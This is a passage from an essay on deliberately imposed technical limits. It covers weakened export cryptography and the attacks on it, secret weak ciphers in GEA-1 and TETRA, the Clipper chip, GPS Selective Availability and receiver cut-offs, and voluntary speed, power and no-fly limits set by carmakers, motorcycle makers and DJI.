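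Princeton CITP estimated that factoring a 512-bit key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, which was too long to do during a live connection. But many servers created one export key when they started up and kept using it, because generating RSA keys takes computation. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) points out that "Web servers are rarely restarted." An attacker could therefore pay the $100 once for each website and then attack further visitors for almost nothing.

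Estimates of how many sites were exposed vary because researchers counted different groups. Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* reports that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates supported export-grade RSA on the day of the announcement. Beurdouche and colleagues give more than 25% for all secure web servers, and Princeton CITP gives about 12% for popular sites. The National Security Agency's public site was also exposed. Most mobile browsers, including Safari and Chrome, had the bug.

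The Logjam attack followed in May 2015. It exploits Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a shared secret even if others can read their messages. Both computers use the same large prime number in their calculations, and an eavesdropper would have to solve a hard problem, the discrete logarithm, to learn the secret. The export suites limited the prime to 512 bits.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that begins much like FREAK. The attacker changes the browser's request to the export version, and the site sends back a short prime with its signature. The signature covers the prime but not the name of the cipher suite, so the attacker can relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The flaw is in the protocol, so even a browser that followed the standard perfectly would accept the reply. Browser makers responded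 by refusing short primes.

Most of the computation needed to break a Diffie–Hellman exchange depends only on the prime. After a week of computing for each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break individual connections in a median of 70 seconds. They kept Firefox waiting during that time by sending it harmless warning messages. Of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, 8.4% were vulnerable. Adrian and colleagues needed to prepare only two primes to cover 92% of these sites, largely because the Apache web server came with one built in.

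The DROWN attack of March 2016 works even if the visitor's browser supports no weak mode. It uses servers that still accept SSL version 2, which was obsolete by 1996. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections and sends altered copies of their encrypted secrets to a server that accepts the old protocol and has the same RSA key. Sending them takes about 40,000 connections to that server.

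The attacker sends the server altered copies of the encrypted secrets from recorded connections. In export mode, the server replies to each copy with a message encrypted under a key with only 40 secret bits. By searching for that key, the attacker learns whether the altered secret had the right format and, if so, part of its contents. Enough of these answers reveal the secret of one recorded connection. The searches take about 2⁵⁰ steps in total, as many as a thousand complete searches for a 40-bit key. Aviram and colleagues did them in under eight hours for $440.

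Only 17% of secure web servers accepted SSL version 2, but Aviram and colleagues found that 33% were vulnerable. Companies often used one RSA key on several machines, so a forgotten mail server that still accepted SSL version 2 could expose a well-maintained website.

Operators fixed FREAK much faster than DROWN. By Adrian's figures, support for export-grade RSA among servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7% to 6.5% within a week and to 1.8% within about a year. The share of such servers vulnerable to DROWN fell only from 22% to 16% in the first 25 days. Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that switching off a cipher is easy, but tracking down an old program can be hard, particularly if it runs on another server or in another country.

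Adrian also thought that probably nobody had used any of the three attacks, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK. FREAK also depended on a programming mistake, and DROWN on careless reuse of keys, so the export rules were not the only cause. Still, website operators were repairing damage from a policy that had ended about fifteen years earlier, and the people at risk included Americans, whom the policy was never meant to restrict.

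### Ciphers with a secret weakness

Anyone who checked could find out that export browsers used 40-bit keys. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had two ciphers with nominally much longer keys, but it kept their designs secret, so users couldn't see how weak the encryption was.

ETSI's experts designed GEA-1 in 1998 to protect mobile internet traffic on second-generation phone networks. It takes a 64-bit key, but Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, found that it offers only 40 bits of security. The cipher uses the key to fill three registers, which then produce the stream of bits that scrambles the data. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them and should have nearly 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but they have only 2⁴⁰. The researchers tried a million random variations of the design and found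 no weakness nearly that large, so the flaw is very unlikely to be an accident.

ETSI had required a cipher that was "generally exportable". A French decree of the same year exempted encryption from some controls if an attacker could break it with at most 2⁴⁰ trials, although no published document connects the decree to the cipher's design. TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* reports that an ETSI spokesperson later said export rules had limited the cipher's strength.

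ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, two years after other researchers reverse-engineered it and demonstrated an attack. Beierle's team still found it in current Android phones and iPhones in 2021, according to CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), a statement from their research group in Bochum. By then it posed little danger, because most data travelled over newer networks with further layers of encryption.

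TEA1 was a more serious case. It is one of four original ciphers for TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, railways, pipelines and power companies use worldwide. ETSI reserved the stronger TEA2 for European emergency services and a few other users, and offered TEA1 for general use. TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted the cipher from a Motorola radio and searched all the compressed keys in 52 seconds with an ordinary graphics card.

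Manufacturers could see the design only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that a key with a full 80 bits of strength "wouldn't be exportable". An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew the key's strength had been reduced and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. In reply, the researchers' company, Midnight Blue, ran the attack on a consumer laptop from 1998.

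Some officials had long known that the encryption was weak. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) notes that a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about Italian TETRA radios for Iran, mentions encryption of "less than 40-bits". Meijer and colleagues argue that secrecy mostly kept the design from customers and academics, since hostile states could probably get it anyway.

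Secrecy also removed most of the competitive pressure. Buyers of export browsers could complain or choose a foreign product, but a railway that believed it had 80-bit encryption had no reason to do either. The weakness in TEA1 lasted about 25 years before the public learned of it. It is still hard to remove because a secure replacement won't work with existing TEA1 equipment, so an operator has to update or replace every radio on its network.

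ETSI has since published the old algorithms, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, but Midnight Blue then found related problems. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that networks supporting several TETRA ciphers use the same key for all of them. Somebody who recovers the key through TEA1 can therefore read traffic that TEA2 or TEA3 was supposed to protect, much as DROWN exposed modern websites through an obsolete protocol. Some users add another layer of encryption for safety, but one version of it cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to The Stack. Asked about this, Murgatroyd said that suppliers and customers choose the key length together and must comply with export controls, as heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports.

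### The Clipper chip

The US government had also tried to get access to encrypted calls without weakening the encryption. In 1993 the White House introduced the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed for telephones. Its cipher had full 80-bit strength, but the chip had a built-in limit: it could not keep the government out. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key. At the start of a call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing that call's key in encrypted form. Investigators with legal authority could combine the two halves of the chip's key to decrypt the call's key.

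In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to bypass the key escrow. The receiving chip used only a 16-bit checksum to verify the extra block, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call was then strongly encrypted, and investigators could not use the escrowed key to decrypt it.

A worse problem by then was that hardly anyone wanted the chip. Nobody had to use Clipper, and the government bought thousands of AT&T's Clipper devices to get the market started. Private buyers could choose encryption without escrow, including PGP, a free program that had been spreading online since 1991. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a chip whose keys the American government held. Nvidia has since cited Clipper's failure to argue against controls built into AI chips.

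The government had dropped Clipper by 1996, but it kept pursuing the idea behind it through the export rules. That year's policy let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. The Congressional Research Service describes the 1998 relaxation as a retreat from those requirements.

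## The deliberate error in civilian GPS

While the US government was weakening the encryption that companies could export, it was also making the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate for civilians. The US military built GPS and runs it, but anyone can use it for free. For most of the 1990s, its satellites broadcast a deliberate error, called Selective Availability, that could shift the position a civilian receiver calculated by about 100 metres. The military wanted to stop enemies from aiming weapons with an American system.

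### How the error worked

A GPS satellite is essentially a very accurate clock with a radio transmitter. It broadcasts the time and details of its orbit, and a receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal that takes 0.07 seconds to arrive has travelled about 21,000 kilometres. With a perfect clock, a receiver could work out its position from three such distances. Receivers have cheap clocks, so they use a fourth satellite and solve for their three coordinates and their clock's error together.

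According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Selective Availability had two parts. The satellites' clocks ran fast or slow by a varying amount, and the satellites also sent false details of their orbits. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock error of a third of a millionth of a second makes a satellite seem 100 metres nearer or farther away. Both parts followed a secret code. Military receivers had a security module with a cryptographic key, which let them calculate the error and remove it. The government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* says the error varied in a way that prevented civilians from removing it by averaging a few minutes of readings.

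With the error on, a civilian receiver was within about 100 metres of its true position 95% of the time. The error could put a car's navigation system one or two blocks off course. With it off, the 100 metres fell to 10 to 20, an official told reporters at the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000). Lopez, a journalist at Flight International, reports that an air sports federation later checked this by driving a receiver past surveyed points in south-east England. The receiver's positions were off by 13.8 metres on average and by 32 metres at most.

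The error also hampered the American military. The military switched it on in March 1990, then reduced it to zero or nearly zero that September for the operation that became the Gulf War. It did so because American forces did not have enough receivers with keys, according to the National Research Council's 1995 report *The Global Positioning System*. The change also gave better accuracy to any Iraqi with a civilian receiver. The military restored the error in July 1991 and later reduced it again for the occupation of Haiti.

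### Cancelling the error from the ground

Users could cancel the error without breaking the code, by a method called differential GPS. Ignoring smaller errors, it works like this:

1. An operator puts a receiver at a point whose exact position surveyors have measured. The station calculates how far away a satellite should be, say 21,000,000 metres.
2. It then measures the distance from the satellite's signal and gets 21,000,060 metres, which is 60 too many.
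3. It broadcasts this correction by radio, along with corrections for the other satellites in view and the rate at which each error is changing.
4. A boat nearby measures 21,040,060 metres to the same satellite. Its receiver subtracts 60, does the same for the other satellites, and works out the boat's position from the corrected distances.

According to the GPS handbook published by SatSleuth, one station can serve any number of users because the clock error is the same for every receiver. The effect of the false orbit details varies slightly with a receiver's location, so a correction becomes less accurate farther from the station. Wide-area networks deal with this by broadcasting separate corrections for each satellite's orbit.

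The corrections had to be frequent, because the error kept changing. The military had agreed that its rate of change would not itself change by more than 19 millimetres per second in any second. If a station sends both the error and its rate of change, the part left uncorrected after t seconds is at most

½ × 0.019 × t² metres.

With Selective Availability on, a differential GPS correction was off by 0.95 metres after ten seconds. To keep the error below 20 centimetres, the station had to send a new correction about every four and a half seconds. The National Research Council calculated that a correction would stay that accurate for 22 minutes without Selective Availability. The deliberate error therefore made differential GPS use more radio capacity but did not stop it from working.

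| Receiver | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civilian, with the deliberate error | 100 metres |
| Military, with keys | 21 metres |
| Civilian, without the deliberate error | 10–20 metres |
| Civilian, with differential correction | 1–7 metres |

Differential GPS thus substituted for the accuracy that the military withheld. A fishing crew using it could find their position more precisely than a soldier who had only a keyed receiver.

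US government agencies were among the biggest suppliers of this substitute. In 1995 the Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were planning networks that together would cover the whole country. In 2000 the Department of Transportation was spending $100 million to $120 million a year on such systems, while the military was still broadcasting the error that these systems removed. The department would have needed some of them even without the error, because aircraft landing in poor visibility need an accuracy of about a metre and a warning if a satellite fails. The government kept the networks running after the error ended.

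The Pentagon knew about differential GPS but thought enemies would more likely use the ordinary civilian signal, which took less skill. Some officials added that American forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council committee disagreed. A small station takes less than an hour to install and can transmit in short, weak bursts that are hard to detect. The committee expected that any enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also use differential GPS. It called continuing to rely on the error "a strategy that will ultimately fail" and recommended setting the error to zero immediately. It argued that the military should instead jam the civilian signal in war zones.

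### The decision to end it

Congress took up the same idea in a law of February 1996, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The law barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after 1 May that year unless it submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces in another way. The plan had to keep GPS usable for American forces and civilians. The error stayed on after the deadline, so the Pentagon presumably submitted a plan.

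In March the president approved a directive, summarised in the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996). It committed the government to ending the error within a decade, while giving the military time to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide each year whether to keep the error. The directive also required the Pentagon to develop ways to prevent hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use.

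The military's review began in December 1998 and took 14 months. In February 2000 the joint staff recommended setting the error to zero, at about the time the military ran a final test of its ability to block GPS in a chosen region. The defence secretary concluded that the error had "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the benefits of better civilian accuracy, according to declassified papers held by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026). *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) announced the change on 1 May, and the error disappeared that night. The change took only a software command to the satellites, and receivers that people already owned became more accurate at once.

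The Pentagon could still reactivate the error after turning it off, and Clinton had ordered it to do nothing that would remove that ability. Aviation Today reported that industry groups objected strongly, because aircraft navigation systems would still need complicated software to correct an error that might return. Manufacturers would also have trouble testing that software while no satellite was broadcasting the error.

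Officials said repeatedly that they did not intend to use Selective Availability again. The government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) repeated this a month after the September 11 attacks. But users had only these assurances until September 2007, when President Bush agreed to stop buying satellites with the feature. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) specifies that the next generation, GPS III, would not have it.

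### Why the error ended in 2000

The GPS industry had wanted the error gone for years. A consultant's forecast for the National Research Council put the 2004 market for GPS equipment at $64 billion without the error and $42 billion with it. Both numbers look much too high beside the government's 2000 forecast of $16 billion for 2003, though the two forecasts may have counted different things. Foreign customers were also reluctant to depend on a system that the American military deliberately degraded. A study for Congress, reported by Lopez, found that the error "sustains foreign doubts" about the American commitment to civilian users.

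Some American companies benefited from the error because they sold equipment and services that corrected it. The National Research Council expected their advantage over foreign competitors to disappear within a year or two. Commercial pressure helps explain why the government promised in 1996 to end the error, but not why it ended it in 2000, six years before the deadline.

Rival satellite systems were another reason, and officials were less open about this one. Russia's GLONASS had no deliberate error and was about as accurate as undegraded GPS. The European Union was considering its own system, Galileo. On 28 April 2000, Clinton's national security adviser and his science adviser, Neal Lane, told him in a secret memo, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Three days later Lane hosted the press briefing, where a Commerce Department official told reporters that foreign systems were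 "not really a driver" of the decision.

The memo suggests that Galileo did matter, but it says only that the effect on Europe "may be useful", and it argues mostly from civilian benefits and low military risk. If the aim was to stop Galileo, it failed. The receivers described in *NEO-M8* (2025), a data sheet from the Swiss manufacturer u-blox, can use Galileo as well as GPS, GLONASS and China's BeiDou.

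Aviation Today collected other theories from the internet, including that the White House wanted to help Vice President Gore's election campaign or strengthen the American position at a radio conference that month. Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defence at the briefing, denied that the conference was a motive.

The spread of differential GPS had made the error much less useful to the military. The National Research Council already recognized this in 1995, but the error lasted another five years.

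The new ability to block GPS regionally fits the timing better. Money told reporters that the military would not give up the error until it had another way to deny the signal to an enemy, and that the decision followed tests showing that it did. He had an interest in presenting the change as the military's own choice, and he refused to explain how the blocking worked. But he did not invent the condition afterwards, because Congress had set nearly the same one in 1996. The final test also came about two months before Clinton signed the order.

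The military had therefore found a replacement for the limit that was in several ways better. Selective Availability affected the whole world at once, whereas the new method could block the signal around a battlefield and leave it intact elsewhere. Money told reporters that blocking the Balkans, for instance, would not cause a problem for people in Berlin or Athens. Jamming also defeats differential GPS, because a receiver that can't pick up the satellites has nothing to correct. Commercial and foreign pressure gave the government reasons to end the error, but without the replacement the Pentagon would probably have kept it longer. According to Aviation Today, many observers had expected the error to last until 2003 or 2004.

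### Cut-offs for speed and altitude

Civilian receivers also have a limit that has survived. A receiver that works at very high speed could help guide a missile, so many receivers stop giving a position when they calculate that they are moving too fast or too high. This limit is in the receiver's software and does not affect the satellites' signal.

An older version of the US Munitions List, reproduced in Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV*, covered receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18,300 metres) and at 1,000 knots or more (about 514 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of an airliner). Because the rule joined the two conditions with "and", a receiver that stopped working only when it exceeded both limits would have stayed outside it.

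Some makers were stricter than that. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* describes a receiver from the American company Trimble that cuts out above 1,000 knots or above 18,000 metres, and keeps resetting until it is back within both limits. In *Question about ZED-F9P GPS implementation*, a contributor to a hobbyists' forum suggests that cutting out at either limit is the easiest way for a manufacturer to be sure it complies with the rules.

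The stricter reading causes trouble for people who fly weather balloons, which move slowly but can rise above 30,000 metres. They can avoid the problem by choosing another receiver. According to the same forum thread, u-blox limits one model to 50,000 metres and 500 metres per second, and one contributor found that it worked very well on high balloon flights. The altitude limit thus came partly from the makers' own caution, and a company could relax it for balloonists while keeping the speed limit.

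More recent rules focus on speed. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022) describes stricter controls on receivers designed for aircraft or other airborne uses that work above 600 metres per second. The threshold comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among several countries to limit the spread of missiles. Ordinary commercial receivers face much lighter rules. Receivers for spacecraft have their own category, and exporters can send them to 37 allied countries without a licence under certain conditions.

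Few buyers have a reason to object to the speed cut-off, because no phone, car or ship comes near it. A maker that removed it from an airborne receiver would gain only a few customers and bring the product under missile export controls. Other countries in the export control regime have agreed to the same threshold, so competitors there put little pressure on the maker to remove it. Selective Availability, by contrast, made every ordinary civilian receiver less accurate at all times.

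It is harder to tell how much the cut-off achieves. A government that can build a long-range missile can probably also build or obtain a receiver without the restriction, so the cut-off may mainly stop people who have to rely on ordinary commercial parts.

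## Voluntary speed, power and no-fly limits on vehicles

Carmakers, motorcycle makers and the Chinese drone company DJI have limited their products without a law requiring it. Rivals adopted several of these limits together, and those shared limits test the repeated-game condition in practice. Under that condition, a firm keeps a shared limit if it would gain less by breaking it first than it would lose once its rivals broke it too. Volvo and DJI each acted alone, so they had no agreement to break.

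| Limit | Who kept it | Who stayed out | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h, cars sold in Japan | Japanese makers | Foreign makers | From the mid-1970s |
| 280 horsepower, cars sold in Japan | Japanese makers | Foreign makers | 1989–2004 |
| 250 km/h, fast German cars | BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Audi and others | Porsche | From 1987, with paid exceptions later |
| 300 km/h, motorcycles | Japanese and European makers | A few later models | From about 2000 |
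| 180 km/h, Volvo cars | Volvo | All its main rivals | From 2020 |
| No-fly zones, DJI drones | DJI | Rivals such as Autel | 2013 to 2024–25 |

### Japan's limits on speed and power

In the mid-1970s the Japanese police and government were worried about *bosozoku*, gangs who raced through traffic on motorcycles and in cars. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) suggested that its members limit new cars to 180 km/h. *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008), by the motoring journalist Peter Lyon in The Japan Times, describes a device that cuts fuel to the engine at that speed. Nobody seems sure why the makers chose 180, but an industry insider told Lyon that it was roughly the top speed of an ordinary Japanese car at the time. The legal maximum on expressways was 100 km/h, so the limiter didn't prevent any lawful driving on the road.

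In 1988 annual road deaths passed 10,000, and JAMA asked its members to limit engine power as well. The most powerful Japanese cars then had about 280 metric horsepower, and the makers set the limit at that level, so none of them had to weaken a car it already sold. (Many English-language accounts give the limit as 276 because they use British horsepower.) The makers timed the limit to coincide with the launch of the Fairlady Z, a sports car with exactly 280 horsepower. Nissan's *Fairlady Z 300ZX* dates the launch to July 1989.

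JAMA hoped the limit would improve safety and also prevent a power race among its members. An unsourced post on a Lexus owners' forum, *Gentlemans agreement removed*, says that the ceiling was supposed to last only three years, but that the makers kept it when the economy weakened because it held down their costs. The post is weak evidence, but its explanation is plausible. If all the makers had raised power together, each would have paid for the development and won few customers from the others.

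Many Japanese sports-car engines could eventually have produced well over 400 horsepower, according to Lyon. This probably helped the agreement last, because a maker that advertised 350 horsepower could expect its rivals to catch up quickly by retuning engines they already built.

### Whether the cars obeyed the ceiling

Nissan rated all three generations of the Skyline GT-R that it sold between 1989 and 2002 at 280 horsepower. For *We test every generation of Nissan GT-R*, CarAdvice tested one of each on the same dynamometer, a machine that measures the power reaching the wheel hubs. The oldest car delivered 230 horsepower, the middle one 285 and the newest 308.

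Cars lose some power between the engine and the wheels. If these cars lost 13%, the figure CarAdvice suggests for a later GT-R, the three engines produced about 264, 328 and 354 horsepower. But the middle car had non-standard air filters, and its mechanics thought it unusually strong even before it had them. The newest was a special version with larger turbochargers. Only the oldest car was completely standard, and on this test it may well have been within the ceiling.

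Other tests of the oldest model gave higher figures. In Jalopnik's *I Took My Nissan Skyline GT-R To A Dyno*, the owner measured about 320 horsepower from a car with a modified exhaust, and a specialist told him that unmodified ones usually produce about the same. Lyon also writes that some GT-Rs actually produced more than 320. The evidence about the first generation therefore conflicts, though the later cars almost certainly exceeded the limit.

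The makers therefore followed the agreement more closely in the power they advertised than in the power their engines produced. Rivals could see an advertised 320 horsepower as soon as the brochure came out, but they needed a dynamometer to detect power that a maker hadn't disclosed. In the repeated game, breaches that are hard to see usually make a shared limit less stable. Here the secrecy also made breaches less profitable, because a maker could not advertise power it officially denied. Enthusiasts found out anyway, but most buyers probably relied on the brochure.

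Some open breaches did no visible damage either. Subaru sold limited editions with 293, 300 and 320 horsepower while the ceiling was in force, according to *JDM 280horsepower gentlemans agreement came to the end* (go go go, 2004), a forum post summarising a report in the newspaper Sankei. Rivals may have thought a small batch of special cars was not worth a power race.

### What ended one limit and spared the other

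Foreign carmakers had never joined the agreement. By 2004 Porsche and AMG, the performance division of Mercedes-Benz, were selling cars with 400 horsepower in Japan, as go go go notes. Japanese makers were selling more powerful versions of their own cars abroad, such as the Lexus LS, and found it inefficient to build to two standards. Some people in the industry thought the ceiling also held back brakes and suspension, which engineers were designing for 280 horsepower while foreign rivals designed theirs for much more.

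Lyon writes that JAMA's chairman, Itaru Koeda, called for an end to the ceiling in July 2004, but the summary of the Sankei report appeared on the forum in June. Koeda said that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, which had fallen below 8,000 a year. Experts had doubted the link since the mid-1990s and credited airbags, better seat belts and antilock brakes for the fall. The ceiling's effect would have been hard to measure, because so many improvements arrived at once and cars were more powerful than their ratings. JAMA also had a commercial reason in 2004 to conclude that speed and road deaths were unrelated.

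Apart from limited editions like Subaru's, the first car officially above the old ceiling was the 300-horsepower Honda Legend, which went on sale on 7 October 2004 (Honda, 2004). Within about four years, Nissan was selling a GT-R with 480 horsepower. The Japanese makers had waited for their association to lift the limit before competing on advertised power in ordinary models. They had held one another to the limit for 15 years, but they had no way to retaliate against Porsche, which was not part of the agreement.

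The 180 km/h limiter outlasted the power ceiling, although the same association had proposed both and foreign cars were exempt from both. Lyon wrote that every car built in Japan for the domestic market still had the limiter in 2008. The most likely explanation is that buyers gave up so little by accepting it. A driver can feel extra horsepower when joining an expressway, but can lawfully exceed 180 km/h only on a track. Nissan allowed for track use in its new GT-R, which has a speedometer marked up to 340 km/h. According to the Japanese magazine OPENERS, a driver at a circuit can switch off the limiter with a simple input inside the car.

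A second power ceiling survives in Japan, where the makers of *kei* cars, a class of very small car with its own regulations, still limit them to 64 horsepower. Honda (2026) described this as a "self-limitation on output" and said that its engineers had seen untapped potential in the power unit of an electric kei car, the N-ONE e:. They used the unit in the Super-ONE, a wider car outside the class. It has 64 horsepower until the driver presses a button on the steering wheel, which raises it to 95, according to *Honda Super-One full details revealed* (2026). Foreign makers have sold very few kei cars, so this agreement has faced much less outside competition than the 280-horsepower ceiling did.

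### Germany's 250 km/h limiter

Large parts of the German autobahn have no speed limit, and carmakers have long wanted to keep it that way. In 1987 BMW launched the 750i, a twelve-cylinder saloon, and electronically limited it to 250 km/h. BMW did this to defuse efforts by German politicians to impose a general speed limit, according to *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*, European Rubber Journal's reprint of an Automotive News Europe report from about 2005. Mercedes-Benz, Audi and others adopted the same limit.

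Some accounts place the origin earlier. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* traces it to demands from Germany's Green Party in the 1970s, but the Greens did not become a national party until 1980. A 1987 origin fits BMW's role better. BMW Group's *Neue Maßstäbe in der Oberklasse. 25 Jahre BMW 750i* (2012) dates the car to June of that year. On 26 June, a Green member opened a debate in the German parliament on speeding and the "alarming increase" in pile-ups, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 11/21* (1987).

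Porsche never joined the agreement. It sold far fewer cars than the others and depended more on speed, and it benefited as much as they did from an autobahn without speed limits. The other makers had no good way to punish it. They could have dropped their own limiters, but that might have brought on the law they were trying to avoid. They kept to the agreement because of a threat from politicians rather than from rivals, so one small holdout did not have to destroy it.

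Porsche made the limit embarrassing as ordinary cars got faster. By about 2005 the six-cylinder Porsche Boxster, with 239 horsepower, could reach 256 km/h and overtake much more expensive cars that were limited to 250 km/h. A German executive quoted in European Rubber Journal called this "ridiculous". Buyers were also bypassing the limit by replacing the engine-control chip, and one industry analyst said the limit had existed "only on paper for years".

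The members then loosened the limit cautiously, each trying not to be seen going first. Audi sold a few cars limited to 280 km/h as a test, without public discussion. Lexus, which had also adopted the limit, planned to sell cars without it but was "waiting for Audi to make the leap". BMW was preparing models from its M division that could reach up to 320 km/h, and a board member stressed that M was a separate company. Mercedes-Benz did much the same through AMG, which would raise the limit to 280 or 300 km/h on request. Competition alone would have given Lexus little reason to wait for Audi, but the first maker to drop the limit would presumably have drawn most of the political criticism.

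None of this restored full speed to ordinary models. *No speed-limiters for Porsche* (Taylor, 2019) reported that Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz still generally limited their cars to 250 km/h in March 2019. Customers can pay for a higher limit. Autocar India's *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter* describes an AMG Driver's Package that raises the limit to 300 km/h for a substantial extra charge, and argues that the price keeps down the number of drivers who can go that fast.

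Makers first adopted the limiter to avoid a law, but they now remove it for a fee, much as IBM did with its governor. This makes the limit easier to keep, because a maker that dropped it for everyone would lose the income from the package and gain few customers. Most buyers who want the extra speed can already pay for it.

Makers who agree to hold back a technology also run a legal risk. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW, Audi, Porsche and Volkswagen €875 million for a cartel that restricted technical development of systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, as WSGR's *EU Commission Breaks New Ground by Fining German Carmakers* (2021) explains. The case did not concern speed limiters, but a promise among rivals not to outdo each other can be an illegal restraint on competition even if its purpose is good. Companies that want to keep a shared limit therefore have a reason to write down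 as little as possible, which makes it harder for them to agree on what counts as a breach.

### The motorcycle makers' 300 km/h limit

Motorcycle makers competed in the 1990s for the title of fastest production bike. Honda's Super Blackbird held it at 176 mph (283 km/h) until Suzuki launched the Hayabusa in 1999, according to the National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa*. According to Cycle World's *The Suzuki Hayabusa*, the magazine measured that year's model at 194 mph (312 km/h) with a radar gun, and in 2000 the makers agreed on a 300 km/h limit to keep governments from intervening.

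The makers had some reason to fear regulation. The museum mentions rumours of new laws and import bans, and Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed* describes a movement in Europe to impose the same 300 km/h limit by law. Kawasaki's American branch told Cycle World that its ZX-12R of 2000 could go faster, but that the company had restricted it to fit the proposed European limits. The agreement itself is less certain. SlashGear's *The Unspoken Rule* recounts the makers' pact and then adds, "Or at least that's how the story goes." Kawasaki's explanation would make sense even without a pact, if each maker had separately decided to stay below the proposed limit.

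Breaches of this limit are easy to see because a maker has to publish a record speed to gain prestige from it, and magazines routinely test fast motorcycles. Higher speeds are also expensive to reach. At 300 km/h, most of a motorcycle's power goes to overcoming air resistance, and the power needed for this rises with roughly the cube of the speed, so going 10% faster takes about a third more power (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Each maker could save that expense if the others did too, and hardly any customers had a road where they could notice the difference.

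In 2007 the small Italian company MV Agusta sold a motorcycle called the F4 R 312, named for its claimed top speed of 312 km/h. That was no faster than the Hayabusa that Cycle World tested eight years earlier, and it did not start another speed race like the one in the 1990s. MV Agusta's motorcycle was expensive and took few sales from Honda or Suzuki. They had little to gain by retaliating, and doing so might have revived the demand for a law.

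### Volvo's cap

Volvo Cars announced in March 2019 that it would limit all its new cars to 180 km/h, and introduced the cap in 2020. The company argued that above certain speeds neither a car's safety systems nor well-designed roads can prevent severe injuries, and that people do not recognise the danger. It also wanted a debate about whether carmakers have a right, or even a duty, to restrict what their customers do. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company had no firm answer but thought it should take the lead.

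Volvo pointed out that speeding caused 25% of American traffic deaths in 2017. Its 180 km/h (112 mph) cap could prevent only a small part of those deaths, because few can have involved a car travelling faster than that. The highest speed limit in the United States is 85 mph, and a driver can be speeding at 40 mph. According to carsales' *All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h*, Volvo is thought to have considered a lower limit but chosen 180 km/h as the best balance between safety and what buyers would accept.

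Volvo introduced its speed cap without any promise from its rivals to do the same. In the week of the announcement, Porsche's chief executive, Oliver Blume, ruled out speed limiters on any Porsche. Volvo had also felt pressure from buyers in Germany, where they could use the extra speed. In 2020 Volvo Cars said the cap was worthwhile "even if this means losing potential customers".

If Volvo lost many customers because of the speed cap, the loss does not stand out in its sales. Volvo sold about 705,000 cars in 2019 and a record 763,000 in 2024. These totals don't show the cap's effect on their own, because the pandemic, a chip shortage and a wave of new electric models also affected sales. No published study seems to have measured the cap's effect on deaths or injuries. Volvo later launched its EX30 and EX90 electric cars with the same maximum speed, which suggests the company did not find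 the cap very costly.

The repeated-game condition barely applies to Volvo, because no rival was limiting its own cars in return. Volvo only had to decide whether the cap was worth the lost sales. Outside Germany that loss was probably small, and a company that had advertised safety for decades could offset some of it with publicity. The choice would have been very different for a brand that sold mainly on speed, as Blume's answer showed.

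### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced geofencing, which restricted where its drones could fly. Consumer drones were new then, and few countries had detailed rules for them. DJI (2025) describes geofencing as a voluntary safety feature meant to stop pilots from accidentally entering the airspace around places such as airports, prisons and government buildings.

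The drone found its position by satellite and compared it with a stored map of zones. In the mildest zones, the pilot only saw a warning. In others, the pilot could unlock the drone through an account that DJI had verified, for example by phone number. In the most sensitive zones, the motors would not start, and a drone approaching from outside would stop at the boundary. Pilots with permission to fly there had to send DJI proof. DJI then issued a licence that unlocked a specific drone for a specific place and period, and they loaded it before take-off.

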